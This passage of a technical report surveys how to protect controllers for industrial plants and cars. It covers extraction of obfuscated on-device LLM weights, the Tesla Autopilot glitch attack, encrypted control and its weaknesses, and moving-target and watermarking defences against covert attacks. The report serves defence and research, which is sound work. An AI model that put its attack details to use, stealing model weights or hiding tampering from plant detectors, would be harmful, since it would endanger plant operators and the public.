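A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its code and data separate even from the device's operating system. A small controller could run entirely inside one, since the 16,000-weight network described earlier takes up about 64 kilobytes at four bytes per weight. Networks that interpret camera images or language are far larger, and trusted environments are slow and have little memory. Designers therefore send the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary graphics chip, and scramble the weights first so that nobody can read them there.

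Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying an input X by a matrix of weights W. Suppose the trusted environment adds a matrix R of random numbers to W and sends W + R to the graphics chip. The chip returns X(W + R), and the trusted environment subtracts XR to get XW. This hides W well, but computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so using the graphics chip saves the trusted environment no work.

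Practical schemes therefore use scrambling that takes little computation to undo. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that several leading schemes combine the same four operations: reordering the columns of W, rescaling them, changing a small number of entries, and adding a "low-rank" matrix, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the full multiplication takes a million steps per input. If the thin matrices have four columns each, removing the effect of the low-rank matrix takes 8,000 steps.

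The operations take little compute because they leave most of W's structure unchanged, but that structure helps an attacker. Rescaling a column changes its length but not its direction, and reordering the columns changes neither. The low-rank mask alters only a few dimensions. Owners usually start from a public model and train it further, so each secret column still resembles a public one, and an attacker can match them up.

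The trusted environment changes its key every few rounds to stop attackers from accumulating observations. But the weights stay the same, so each new key gives the attacker another view of them. Zhou and colleagues' attack compares these views to remove the low-rank mask, then corrects the remaining errors by training on a small set of examples, typically less than 1% of the original training data. It produced accurate copies of models protected by three schemes published at major conferences in 2025.

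One of the three, ArrowCloak, came from researchers who had just broken its predecessors. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a separate attack on it that needs no queries or training data. Zhou and colleagues propose two further scrambling operations, which reduced the copies' accuracy, on average, to what an attacker could achieve from the model's outputs alone. However, they tested these only against their existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the change would adapt. *Amulet* (2025) offers a mathematical proof that its scrambled weights contain no information about the originals, which is a better basis for trust than surviving the attacks tried so far.

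Controllers may be easier to protect than language models in this respect. Both 2026 attacks rely on a public starting model, which a small controller trained from scratch doesn't have, and such a controller may also not need to leave the trusted environment. The cheapest devices are harder to protect. According to a survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise, masking, obfuscation and even standard network encryption require too much computation for the smallest microcontrollers, though these devices can still check at start-up that their software is genuine.

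Researchers have also used timing to identify the structure of networks. They measured how long each operation took on a phone's graphics chip and were 97% accurate, even after the developers had disguised the names of the operations. Even if the hardware works perfectly, attackers can still study inputs and outputs, and some of the attackers in the previous section made working copies with only that access.

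### Limiting and blurring the outputs

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet can limit what each customer learns. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes services that refuse queries beyond a quota, make users solve a computational puzzle before each answer, or look for unnatural patterns in the queries. All three defences are hard to tune because some honest customers also send many queries.

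A controller has to keep responding to the plant, so query limits are impractical on that connection. A loop that runs ten times a second produces 864,000 pairs of readings and commands a day. At that rate, an attacker could record 5,000 steps, the number used to copy cart-pole controllers, in about eight and a half minutes. An eavesdropper also sends no queries, so quotas and pattern detectors would not catch one. Limits can still be useful on a controller's other interfaces, such as a test port or an online simulator. If those are closed, an attacker has to try unusual inputs through the plant, where the operators may notice.

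The other option is to make each output less exact. Take the one-state plant again, with a true coefficient of 0.9, plant noise of about 0.1 and the rule u = −0.5x. Now let the defender add random noise, also of about 0.1, to every command. A single step no longer reveals the rule, so the eavesdropper has to fit a line through many noisy points, and after N steps his typical error is about

0.65 / √N

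The eavesdropper's error is 0.065 after 100 steps and less than 0.007 after 10,000, which take 17 minutes at ten steps a second. In exchange for that 17-minute delay, the variance of the plant's state doubles permanently, because the random commands disturb the plant as much as its own noise does. Rounding the commands to the nearest 0.05 disturbs the plant much less, but the eavesdropper then needs only 100 steps to get within about 0.013.

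Like a watermark, the added noise also lets an eavesdropper who reads the commands as sent estimate how strongly they move the plant. His error in that coefficient is about 1/√N, or 0.01 after the same 17 minutes. A covert attack depends on that coefficient and not on the controller's rule, so the defender has revealed a more valuable secret than the one the noise blurs.

Some of the defences that Zhao and colleagues describe give accurate answers to familiar inputs and deliberately wrong ones to inputs unlike the training data, on the assumption that honest customers rarely send those. This may be reasonable for a service that labels photographs. In a plant, though, sensors produce unfamiliar inputs when something has broken, and a controller that gave wrong commands then would be dangerous.

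### The computer in a Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, runs on a computer inside the car, and Tesla tries to keep that computer's contents private. At the end of 2023, three doctoral students from the Technical University of Berlin showed how they had taken full control of one of these computers. They used a board from a scrapped car and told Tesla what they had found, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Their tools cost about €600, according to Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the programme entry for their talk, says they could extract any code or user data, as well as the key that identifies that individual board to Tesla's servers.

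When the computer starts, each program verifies the signature of the next, beginning with a certificate that has to match a fingerprint stored in the chip. The students briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage during this comparison, causing an error that made the chip accept a certificate of their own. The computer then ran whatever they had signed. They did this without guessing a password or breaking any cryptography.

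In a later talk, *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the next version of the computer. They succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts. At their rate of 33 attempts a second, that is about half an hour of attempts, with a success roughly every six seconds, though they measured this on only one chip. They found no new protection against the method. Tesla had introduced that version in 2023, the year of the first talk, so its designers probably had little time to respond.

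The newer computer encrypts the weights of its neural networks. Tesla's servers send the encrypted weights and, separately, an encrypted copy of the key needed to decrypt them. The computer decrypts the weights only inside a protected memory, and the decrypted weights never leave it. But the decrypted key passed through the ordinary memory of one of the chip's processors, where the team could read it. Someone who has the key can decrypt the weights without access to the protected memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues name the weights as the property most at risk.

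The chip's most basic keys seem to be safe. They are kept in special slots that its encryption circuits can use but software cannot read, and the team recommends using such slots wherever possible. Tesla's scheme was strong in most places, but the attackers got the weight key through a gap in how the chip handled it.

### Is obscurity worth having?

Security researchers have mostly concluded that hiding a system's design does not protect it, or at least that nobody should rely on it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept as "in a technical sense correct" the intuition that, of two equally well-built systems, the one with the secret design is harder to attack. They object to treating secrecy as the main protection because it makes owners overconfident and keeps out people who would have found the flaws. Attackers can still find a hidden flaw, whereas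 many researchers examining an open system can report problems before someone exploits them.

A leak is also hard to reverse, because a company cannot recall copies of a model file. Cars with the same software version presumably contain the same weights, so an attacker who breaks into one board can expose a whole fleet.

Concealment still has some value if it delays attackers and raises their costs, even if the secret eventually gets out. Tesla introduced the older computer in 2019, about four years before the Berlin team's public demonstration. At least one hacker had been privately taking Autopilot computers apart for years by then, so the real delay was shorter. Concealment also protected Tesla mainly against the first attackers, because later ones could read how the attack had been done.

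The usefulness of such a delay depends on what the owner does with it. A carmaker that regularly sends out retrained networks can make a stolen copy outdated. Retraining may restore more secrecy than expected, given how differently the retrained cart-pole controller behaved, but each new version needs fresh safety testing. A chemical plant may run the same controller for twenty years, in which case a four-year delay offers little protection.

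The case for openness has limits too. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws those people find. Thousands of people may examine a popular encryption library, but hardly anyone will volunteer to examine the controller of one water plant. Publishing the controller's weights would give attackers a copy to practise on and might bring very little help.

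It seems sensible to keep weights and training objectives private where this is easy, and to design the plant's protection as if they had already leaked. An owner who argues that a plant is safe because nobody knows how its controller works is making the mistake Hall and colleagues warn about. Secrecy is better used to make attacks slower and harder while other defences protect the plant.

### What other people still need to see

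Secrecy can also keep out people with a legitimate need for access. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman in Florida and badly injured her boyfriend. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the victims' lawyers spent years asking for the car's recording of the crash, which Tesla said it didn't have. In 2024 a hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the memory from the car's computer, under terms both sides had agreed to. Within minutes he found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the recording moments after the crash.

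The recovered data showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and was planning a path through the couple's parked truck. A jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately, and Tesla's lawyer called its handling of it "clumsy". Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

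The lawyers wanted a record of what the car had detected and planned, which they could have received without access to the model weights. On the Autopilot computer, the protection that kept competitors from accessing the models also blocked crash investigators from the camera recordings. A designer can avoid this by encrypting the models and recordings with different keys and giving an independent body a way to unlock the recordings.

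Operators need the sensor readings, the commands, the alarms, a clear indication of which controller is in charge, and a way to take over. Auditors need to know what the designers trained the controller to do and which threats they decided not to guard against. Auditors also need to run the controller in states they choose. After an accident, a regulator needs logs that nobody can alter without being detected, and proof of which software version was running.

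Some of this material would be very useful to an attacker, who could train a copy of the controller on a log of readings and commands and use an auditor's tests in rare conditions to fill the gaps that eavesdropping leaves. Publishing everything is therefore a bad idea, but the owner can let reviewers see it under a duty of confidentiality. Hall and colleagues describe companies that hire outside auditors and often promise in advance to publish the report. Without that promise, a company could hide a bad result.

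A confidential review is of little use if the owner later installs a different model, so the auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the version he examined. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a scheme in which the device's trusted hardware signs two statements, one about the device and one about the model it contains. Such a scheme would let a regulator check that the plant runs the reviewed version without seeing its weights. However, the check depends on the signing key staying secret. The Berlin team extracted the key that identifies a Tesla board to the company's servers, and someone who stole a signing key in the same way could vouch for any model.

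Reviewers who find a flaw usually tell the owner first and publish after there has been time to fix it. Software companies often fix flaws within a few months. A plant that can replace its controller only during an annual shutdown needs longer, and its operators have to know about the flaw in the meantime, even if the public doesn't.

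## Can encryption keep a control loop from being identified?

An attacker who can read a controller's inputs and outputs can copy its behaviour even if the owner keeps the weights secret, so a defender may want to encrypt those signals. Ordinary encryption, the kind that web browsers use, protects them on the network. But the computer that runs the controller has to decrypt each reading before it can calculate a command, so anyone who has broken into that computer can see both the readings and the commands.

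In encrypted control, a device at the plant encrypts the readings, the controller calculates a command from them without decrypting anything, and the device decrypts the command. The owner also encrypts the controller's gains, the numbers by which it multiplies the readings. The key never leaves the plant, so the owner can run the controller on a rented server without revealing the signals or the gains.

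### Multiplying hidden numbers

Encrypted control relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. One such scheme, ElGamal, is simple enough to work by hand. All its arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 23. The plant picks a secret key, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. To encrypt a number m, anyone can pick a random r and compute the pair

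(2^r, m × 8^r)

Suppose the gain is 3 and the reading is 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. With r = 1 the gain encrypts to (2, 1), and with r = 2 the reading encrypts to (4, 3). The server multiplies the pairs element by element and gets (8, 3). To decrypt this, the plant raises 8 to the power of its secret key, 3, and gets 512, which is 6 modulo 23. It then finds the number that gives 3 modulo 23 when multiplied by 6. That number is 12, which is the correct command, 3 × 4.

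An attacker has to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by the prime. This takes seconds when the prime is 23, but nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer when the prime has several hundred digits.

ElGamal can multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. If a command is a sum of several products, the server returns the products separately, and the plant decrypts and adds them. Other schemes, such as Paillier, can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply two of them, so the server must hold the gains unencrypted. Fully homomorphic schemes can do both but need much more computation.

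### A new key at every step

If the key never changes, an attacker who breaks it can read every signal he has recorded. Teranishi, Sadamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Optimal Key Lengths and Control Laws for Encrypted Control Systems*, therefore change the key at every step.

In the example, the plant might add 4 to its secret key, making it 7. The stored gain (2, 1) would now decrypt wrongly, so the plant sends the server the number 4, and the server multiplies the second number in the pair by 2⁴ = 16. The new pair, (2, 16), decrypts to 3 under the new key. The full scheme also randomises the first number. If breaking one key doesn't help break the next, an attacker who wants N samples has to break N keys.

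### How strong must the keys be?

The attacker in this work records encrypted readings, breaks the keys, and uses the decrypted readings to estimate the equations of the loop:

x(k+1) = M x(k) + w(k)

The matrix M describes the plant and controller together. For the one-state plant with the rule u = −0.5x, M is the number 0.4. The designer wants to keep M secret for the plant's lifetime, and two quantities determine whether it stays secret that long.

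The sample deciphering time is how long the attacker needs to break N keys:

τ = 2^λ N / Υ

Here λ is the security parameter, so breaking one key takes at least 2^λ operations, and Υ is the number of operations the attacker's computer performs per second. If λ = 80 and the computer performs 10^18 operations per second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers, one key takes 14 days to break and 10,000 keys take about 380 years. If all 10,000 samples were encrypted with the same key, the attacker could read them all after 14 days.

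The sample identifying complexity, γ(N), is a lower limit on the attacker's expected error after N samples. The error here is the average squared error in the entries of M. Teranishi and Kogiso (2023), in *Optimal Controller and Security Parameter for Encrypted Control Systems*, derive it for an attacker who uses least squares:

γ(N) = n / [(N − 1) tr Ψ]

The plant has n states. Ψ is the controllability Gramian, a matrix that describes how strongly the noise moves the state. The sum of its diagonal entries, tr Ψ, is the total variance of the states when each noise term has a variance of 1. With one state, Ψ is 1 / (1 − M²).

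The designer chooses an acceptable error and a period that the encryption has to last. The loop counts as secure if no N gives the attacker both a γ(N) below that error and a τ within that period. Since γ falls and τ rises with every extra sample, the designer only needs to check the smallest N that brings γ below the acceptable error.

For the one-state loop, Ψ is 1.19. If the designer can accept a typical error of 0.01 in M, the acceptable squared error is 0.0001 and the attacker needs about 8,400 samples. The loop produces these in 14 minutes at ten steps a second, but the attacker from the last example would need about 320 years to decrypt them. A lucky attacker could do somewhat better, because γ limits only the average error.

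### Choosing the controller and key together

Each sample reveals less when the controller keeps the state closer to zero, as with Khojasteh and colleagues' steering signal. In the one-state example, an attacker needs about 200 samples if M is 0.99, 8,400 if it is 0.4 and 10,000 if it is 0.

A designer can therefore choose the controller that makes tr Ψ smallest, work out how many samples the attacker needs, and then pick the shortest key that makes decrypting that many samples take too long. A shorter key means less computation at every step. The two papers give the following results for an attacker with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and an acceptable squared error of one millionth.

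| Plant and period | Keys and controller | Keys to break | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, 50 years | Fixed key | 1 | 1,091 bits |
| Two states, 50 years | Updated keys, slow controller | 18,587 | 734 bits |
| Two states, 50 years | Updated keys, best controller | 384,474 | 641 bits |
| Four states, 10 years | Fixed key | 1 | 1,031 bits |
| Four states, 10 years | Updated keys, best controller | 785,569 | 589 bits |

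Teranishi and colleagues timed the plant's share of the computation on a laptop for the two-state designs. Encrypting one number, decrypting one and updating the key took 2.24 milliseconds with the fixed key, 0.94 with the slow controller and 0.61 with the best one. The time saved matters more on larger plants, which have to encrypt and decrypt many numbers at each step.

The better controller would help less in practice than it does here, because the slow controller it is compared with leaves the loop barely stable and few engineers would use it. The paper's claim that security and control performance do not trade off holds only if large commands carry no penalty. In the one-state example, changing the rule from −0.5x to −0.9x brings M to 0 and forces the attacker to collect 19% more samples, but it also makes the variance of the commands 2.7 times as large.

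Updated keys also have a limited benefit. The trace of Ψ cannot fall below n, so with an acceptable error of one millionth the attacker never needs more than about a million samples, and updating the keys adds at most 20 bits of security. In the four-state example, the designer needs λ = 68 with updated keys and λ = 87 with a fixed one. A designer who doubts the reasoning behind updated keys could use the longer fixed key, which would probably add a millisecond or two for each number.

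### Weaknesses in the guarantee

There are good reasons to doubt that encryption can keep a control loop from being identified. With λ = 68, the supercomputer Fugaku would break one key in about 11 minutes. The server returns each product of a gain and a reading separately, so an attacker who has broken one step's key can divide the products by the readings to get all the gains. Teranishi and colleagues mention that protecting the gains requires a separate calculation. Hiding the gains for ten years requires λ = 87, even if the key changes at every step.

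The formula for τ also assumes that breaking each key takes the full effort. But the updates leave the prime unchanged, and the best-known method of breaking ElGamal can reuse most of its computation for every key with the same prime. In 2015 the Logjam attack took about a week of preparation for one 512-bit prime, and then about a minute to break each key. By 2019 other researchers had solved the underlying problem for a 795-bit prime. The updated-key designs in the table all use primes shorter than 795 bits, so their stated lifetimes are probably far too long.

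An attacker who controls the server and breaks one key can work out the next. In the example, the plant told the server to add 4, so an attacker who has broken the key 3 knows that the next key is 7. In *Optimal Security Parameter for Encrypted Control Systems Against Eavesdropper and Malicious Server*, Teranishi and Kogiso (2023) fix this by leaving the stored gain under its first key and changing only the key for the readings. The server returns three numbers, and the plant decrypts them with both keys. In their example, λ is 74 and the prime has 712 bits. Their method protects the later readings, but the gains now stay under one key that Fugaku could break in about 12 hours.

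The attacker in that paper also injects random commands, because he wants the plant's own matrices, A and B, for a covert attack. Teranishi and Kogiso (2022), in *Sample Identifying Complexity of Encrypted Control Systems Under Least Squares Identification*, had derived a first version of the limit for this case. The later version, for m commands and a large number of samples, is

γ(N) = (m + n) / {(N − 1) [R (tr Ψ_u + m) + tr Ψ]}

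where R is the variance of the injected commands divided by that of the noise, and Ψ_u describes how strongly commands move the state. With R = 100, the attacker in the example needs only 13,159 samples. The defender could lower Ψ_u, but then the plant would respond less to legitimate commands too. However, commands this strong would probably alert a detector or an operator, and the theory does not take that into account.

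### Encrypted controllers in operation

A large quantum computer could break ElGamal whatever the key length, so recent work has moved to schemes based on "learning with errors" (LWE). These schemes hide a message by adding a sum of random numbers, weighted by the numbers in the secret key, and a small random error. They are harder to break when the key contains more numbers (a higher "dimension"). The errors grow with each calculation, and if they grow too large, the plant decrypts the wrong command.

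Park and Kogiso (2026), in *Dynamic-Key Post-Quantum Encrypted Control Against System Identification Attacks*, extend key updates to LWE encryption and work out how to keep the errors small enough. They also found that an earlier encrypted controller's settings, with a dimension of 239, gave only 41 bits of security. They assume a quantum computer as fast as today's best supercomputers, which would break such a key in about a microsecond.

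The best-known test on an industrial system comes from *Employing a Hardware-in-the-Loop Approach to Realize a Fully Homomorphic Controller* (Lois, Sabo and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the University of Pittsburgh and Idaho National Laboratory. The team used a BeagleBone Black, a small single-board computer, to control a simulated small modular reactor. The controller adjusted the control rods in proportion to the difference between the target and measured coolant temperatures. When the team raised the target from 640 to 650 °C, the encrypted and unencrypted versions responded almost identically. Neither reached the target, because proportional control leaves a steady error.

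A full cycle took 151 milliseconds with encryption and 115 without. Both figures include a preset wait of 100 milliseconds, so the remaining time more than tripled, from 15 to 51. Most of the increase came from sending larger messages. A 4-byte signal grew to 48 bytes, and the gain grew from 4 bytes to 3,456. The system used Modbus, an industrial protocol that carries at most 252 bytes of data in a message, so the software had to split the gain across several messages and reassemble it.

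The test shows that an encrypted controller can run on cheap hardware, but its encryption was far too weak for real use because the key's dimension was only 5. The scheme randomises each signal with five numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, so an eavesdropper with the public key can read a signal after at most 243 guesses. With a dimension of 239, each signal would take up about 1.9 kilobytes and the gain about 5.5 megabytes, according to the scheme's formulas. Lois and colleagues leave the effect of longer keys to future work.

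Holaza, Kalúz and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Security*, ran a more demanding controller with much stronger settings. Their plant is a laboratory device in which a fan bends a flexible sensor, and the controller has 10 milliseconds to compute each command. They started with predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and keeps the plant within its limits. The best rule for this device has 14 straight pieces. Choosing the right piece requires comparing numbers, which is very hard under homomorphic encryption, so they replaced the rule with a cubic polynomial that needs only addition and multiplication.

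The encrypted calculation took 3.4 milliseconds on average and at most 6.3 on a fast desktop processor. These times exclude encryption, decryption and any network delay. Holaza and colleagues prove that the polynomial keeps the loop stable and within its limits. By their own measure of control performance, it did 56% worse than the original rule, though they call it close to optimal.

Controllers with a memory can also overflow, because the schemes work with whole numbers. A controller stores 0.9 as 9 and keeps track of the factor of 10. If it multiplies its stored state by 0.9 at every step, the factor grows to 100, then 1,000, and the numbers eventually become too large for the scheme. *Input-Output History Feedback Controller for Encrypted Control with Leveled Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) warns that this can destabilise the loop. Its controller calculates each command from recent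 inputs and outputs, which avoids repeatedly multiplying an encrypted state.

Neural controllers are even harder to encrypt. A common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which requires another comparison. The size of the networks also makes decryption slow. With ElGamal, one layer of 128 by 128 weights would return 16,384 separate products to the plant. At Teranishi and colleagues' fastest speed of 0.14 milliseconds each, decrypting them would take 2.3 seconds per step.

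*Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) reports running a neural controller with each number split into two random-looking parts, one given to each of two servers. It uses a "garbled circuit", which lets two parties jointly compute a function without showing each other their inputs. This approach is generally more efficient than homomorphic encryption, but the owner has to trust that the two servers will not combine their data.

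Homomorphic encryption is still poorly suited to large neural controllers. An owner who trusts the controller's computer, or can fit the controller inside trusted hardware, can protect the network using ordinary encryption, which takes far less computation.

### Getting round the encryption

Homomorphic encryption hides numbers but does not stop people from changing them. An attacker who doubles the second number in the encrypted reading (4, 3) gets (4, 6), which decrypts to 8 instead of the true reading, 4. The attacker does not need to know either decrypted value. Under a scheme that allows addition, an attacker who already has a plant model can also carry out Smith's covert attack on encrypted signals. He chooses the added command and simulates its effect himself, so he can encrypt both with the public key and add them to the encrypted signals.

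Message authentication codes, short tags that only holders of a shared key can compute, prevent such tampering on the network. They do not help if the attacker controls the server, because the plant has to accept the server's commands.

The device at the plant is another target, because it holds the secret key and handles every signal unencrypted. The Berlin team's attack on Tesla's computer shows how an intruder with physical access can obtain such a key. An attacker who has the plant's drawings may need few signals, but the examples in these papers assume that he starts without that knowledge.

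An attacker can also measure the plant himself. Anyone can read a power grid's frequency from a wall socket, and a microphone near a machine can pick up its speed. If an attacker could measure all four states in Teranishi and Kogiso's example with his own sensors, he would not need to break the encryption. At ten steps a second, he would collect the 785,569 samples in about 22 hours. The defender would then have to change the plant or its controller to make those recordings out of date.

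## How can secretly changing a system's parameters expose an attacker?

A covert attacker subtracts his own effect from the readings. This works only while the plant behaves as it did when he measured it, so the defender can catch him by secretly changing the plant.

In the one-state plant, the coefficient of 0.9 leaves 90% of any disturbance after each step. If the plant were a tank, the defender could lower the coefficient to 0.8 by opening a second outlet. The attacker still adds 1 to every command and, in the long run, subtracts 10 from the readings. But in the altered plant the added input raises the state by only 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so the reading is 5 too low.

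The controller follows the rule u = −0.5y, so it then responds to the low reading by pushing the plant up until the reading settles at −1.43 and the true state at 8.57. The detector knows the new coefficient and predicts each reading as 0.8 y(k) + u(k). The size of its residue is 0.1 times the amount the attacker subtracted one step earlier, and it approaches 1. If the noise is about 0.1, a chi-squared detector that checks ten steps at a time and gives a false alarm in one window in a thousand would probably respond within six steps. The plant would have moved about 4 units by then. If nobody acts on the alarm, the new coefficient only reduces the damage from 10 to 8.57.

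### Why the seed acts as a key

The detector has to switch to the new coefficient at the same moment as the plant, or it will raise false alarms. The operator could announce each change over the network, but an attacker who can read the network's traffic would learn of it too. Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*, add that an operator with a secure channel to the plant could expose attacks more simply.

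One proposal is to give the plant's and the operator's computers the same seed, a short secret number, in advance. Each computer feeds the seed into a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns it into a long, random-looking sequence. Both get the same sequence, so they can make the same changes without communicating. If the generator is cryptographically secure, an attacker who has worked out all the past settings still cannot predict the next one.

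Griffioen and colleagues call the seed a "root of trust" because the rest of the defence depends on it. An attacker who steals it can simulate every change and subtract the effect of the attack exactly. A long seed does not make a single setting hard to guess. If there are seven equally likely modes, an attacker without the seed still has one chance in seven of choosing the right one.

### What watermarking can and cannot catch

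Physical watermarking leaves the plant alone and adds a secret random signal η(k) to the commands. In the one-state example, the rule becomes

u(k) = −0.5 y(k) + η(k)

The detector knows η(k), so its residue in normal operation is still just the plant's noise, w(k). Now suppose an attacker replays an old recording. The recorded readings contain the effect of the old watermark, while the detector expects the effect of the current one. The other terms cancel, and the residue is

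w_old(k) + η_old(k) − η(k)

If the noise and the watermark are both about 0.1, the residue's average square rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The ten-step detector would then raise an alarm in about 45% of its windows. At ten steps a second, the first alarm would usually come within a few seconds. But the watermark also doubles the variance of the plant's state, as blurring the commands with noise did.

The table compares this watermark with secretly changing the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.8. It gives the long-run average of the squared residue when the controller holds the plant near zero and the attacker still uses 0.9.

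| Attack | No defence | Watermark | Changed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Replay of an old recording | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Covert attack that adds 1 to each command | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Readings simulated from the commands | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Watermarking can miss a covert attacker, because the attacker leaves the watermark's effect in place. Griffioen and colleagues give this weakness as a reason for changing the plant.

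The attacker in the last row, like the one Khojasteh and colleagues studied, replaces the readings. He reads each command, including the watermark, and reports how a plant with a coefficient of 0.9 would have responded. His error is 0.1 times the fake reading, so it stays tiny while the fake readings are near zero. If the operators move the target to 10, the error rises to about 1 and the detector catches him. A secret change to a plant held near zero may therefore not expose him until the operators move the target.

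### Switching the plant among modes

Griffioen and colleagues describe three ways to build a moving target. In the "hybrid" design, the defender switches the plant's own matrices:

x(k+1) = A_k x(k) + B_k u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C_k x(k) + v(k)

At any time, the three matrices come from a fixed list of modes. The attacker may know the list and how often each mode occurs, but not the order. In this design the attacker falsifies only sensor readings, not commands. The defender knows the order of the modes and wants to find out which sensors' readings are false so he can ignore them.

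An attacker can hide a false signal by making it look like the result of a different starting state. In the one-state plant without noise or commands, if the coefficient is 0.9, the attacker can add 1 to the first reading, 0.9 to the second, 0.81 to the third and so on. The readings then exactly match those of a healthy plant that started 1 unit higher. But if the coefficient is really 0.8 and the plant starts at 5, the same attack changes the first two readings from 5 and 4 to 6 and 4.9. A healthy plant that started at 6 would have given 4.8 as its second reading, so the defender can be certain that the sensor is wrong.

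In general, the defender needs up to 2n readings to be sure, where n is the number of states. The design therefore keeps each mode for at least 2n steps and ensures that no two modes share an eigenvalue. (Eigenvalues are the rates at which a plant's disturbances grow or die away. The one-state plant has only one, its coefficient.) The attacker must also be unable to guess the sequence correctly for ever. Under these conditions, if the plant is noise-free, the defender will with probability 1 identify any sensor that the attacker keeps falsifying.

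A moving-target defence reduces the number of sensors needed to identify compromised ones. To identify q compromised sensors in an ordinary plant, the defender must be able to work out the full state after removing any 2q sensors. With a moving target, the defender only has to be able to do so after removing any q. If a plant has ten sensors and each could determine the state by itself, the number of compromised sensors the defender can identify rises from four to nine.

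The guarantee is weaker with noise. An attacker cannot drive the error in the defender's state estimate to infinity without also driving the residues to infinity. But a finite error can be enough to make a tank overflow, and the theorem does not bound the error an attacker can cause before the detector responds.

Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2016), in *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems*, tested the design on a simulated plant with 15 states, ten sensors and seven modes. The plant switched modes at random every 30 steps. The attacker falsified five sensors and guessed a new mode every 30 steps. The defender detected the attack after two steps and identified all five falsified sensors after ten. The defender's estimator combines a separate estimate from each sensor, which makes it easier to drop a bad sensor. In normal operation, the estimator's average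 squared error was 23.4, compared with 22.9 for the best possible estimator.

In another run, the attacker knew the order of the modes, as an attacker who had stolen the seed would. The error in the state estimate then grew without limit while the residues looked normal.

Detection was quick partly because the plant was artificial. Its modes were random matrices, which differed from one another far more than the settings of a real plant are likely to. Weerakkody and Sinopoli also leave out the changes the controller would need to cope with the switching.

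The most important assumption is that the attacker sees neither the commands nor the true readings, and can only guess the mode. That might be true of someone who warms a thermometer with a heater, but an attacker on the network might see this data, and keeping each mode for 2n steps would give him time to identify it. In the noise-free one-state plant, he could calculate the coefficient from two consecutive readings and the command between them. Griffioen and colleagues acknowledge that the long intervals make sense only because their attacker is guessing.

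### Adding a second system

In the "extended" design, the original plant and its sensors stay as they are, and the defender attaches an auxiliary system whose state, q, depends on the plant's:

q(k+1) = F q(k) + G_k x(k) + H_k u(k) + noise

r(k) = E q(k) + D_k x(k) + noise

The extra sensors report r(k). The matrices E and F are fixed, while the defender draws new random values for G_k, H_k and D_k at every step. The attacker here is much stronger. He can read and alter every command and every reading, including r(k), and he knows the original plant, E, F and the probability distributions of the random matrices. He lacks only the values that the defender draws.

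In the simplest version, the extra sensor's reading r(k) is d_k x(k), where d_k is a secret random number that averages 1 and typically differs from it by 0.5. Suppose a covert attack moves the plant by 10. To hide this, the attacker can subtract exactly 10 from the main sensor's reading, but he would need to subtract 10 d_k from the extra sensor's. If he subtracts 10 every time, he is typically off by 5.

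The controller uses only the original readings, so the original plant performs exactly as before. Weerakkody and Sinopoli prove that an attacker learns nothing about the hidden matrices from the commands, because the matrices never influence the commands.

The defender has to find or build an auxiliary physical system that responds to the plant, fit it with sensors, and vary its behaviour at every step. Weerakkody and Sinopoli suggest using the heat that a reaction gives off, or an electrical circuit with variable resistors and capacitors. The auxiliary system is most useful where it responds to the plant directly. A circuit fed by an existing sensor would be a poor defence against someone who warms that sensor, because the circuit would receive the same false value. If the attacker can only alter messages on the network, ordinary message authentication would usually be simpler.

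Griffioen and colleagues simulated the design on four connected water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors. The auxiliary system, a tub that catches the water, had four states and two extra sensors. The defender varied the tub's length and width. After 200 seconds, the attacker began adding 0.3 volts to the pump commands and tried to subtract the effect. Averaged over 1,000 trials, the detector's statistic was far above its normal level.

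This attacker could have done better. He filled in the hidden matrices with random draws, although their averages would have been a better guess. In the simple example, random draws would give him a typical error of about 7 instead of 5. He also tried to subtract his effect, even though Weerakkody and Sinopoli had already described a better strategy, which is to estimate what the operator expects to see and send that. This minimises the expected squared residue.

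To allow for better attackers, Griffioen and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the average statistic that any attacker with the same information could achieve. This limit was also well above the thresholds that give very few false alarms. They conclude that the detector will, on average, catch any attack on this system. The calculation doesn't establish this, because the limit depends on what the attacker has added and falsified so far, and they calculated it only for this one attack.

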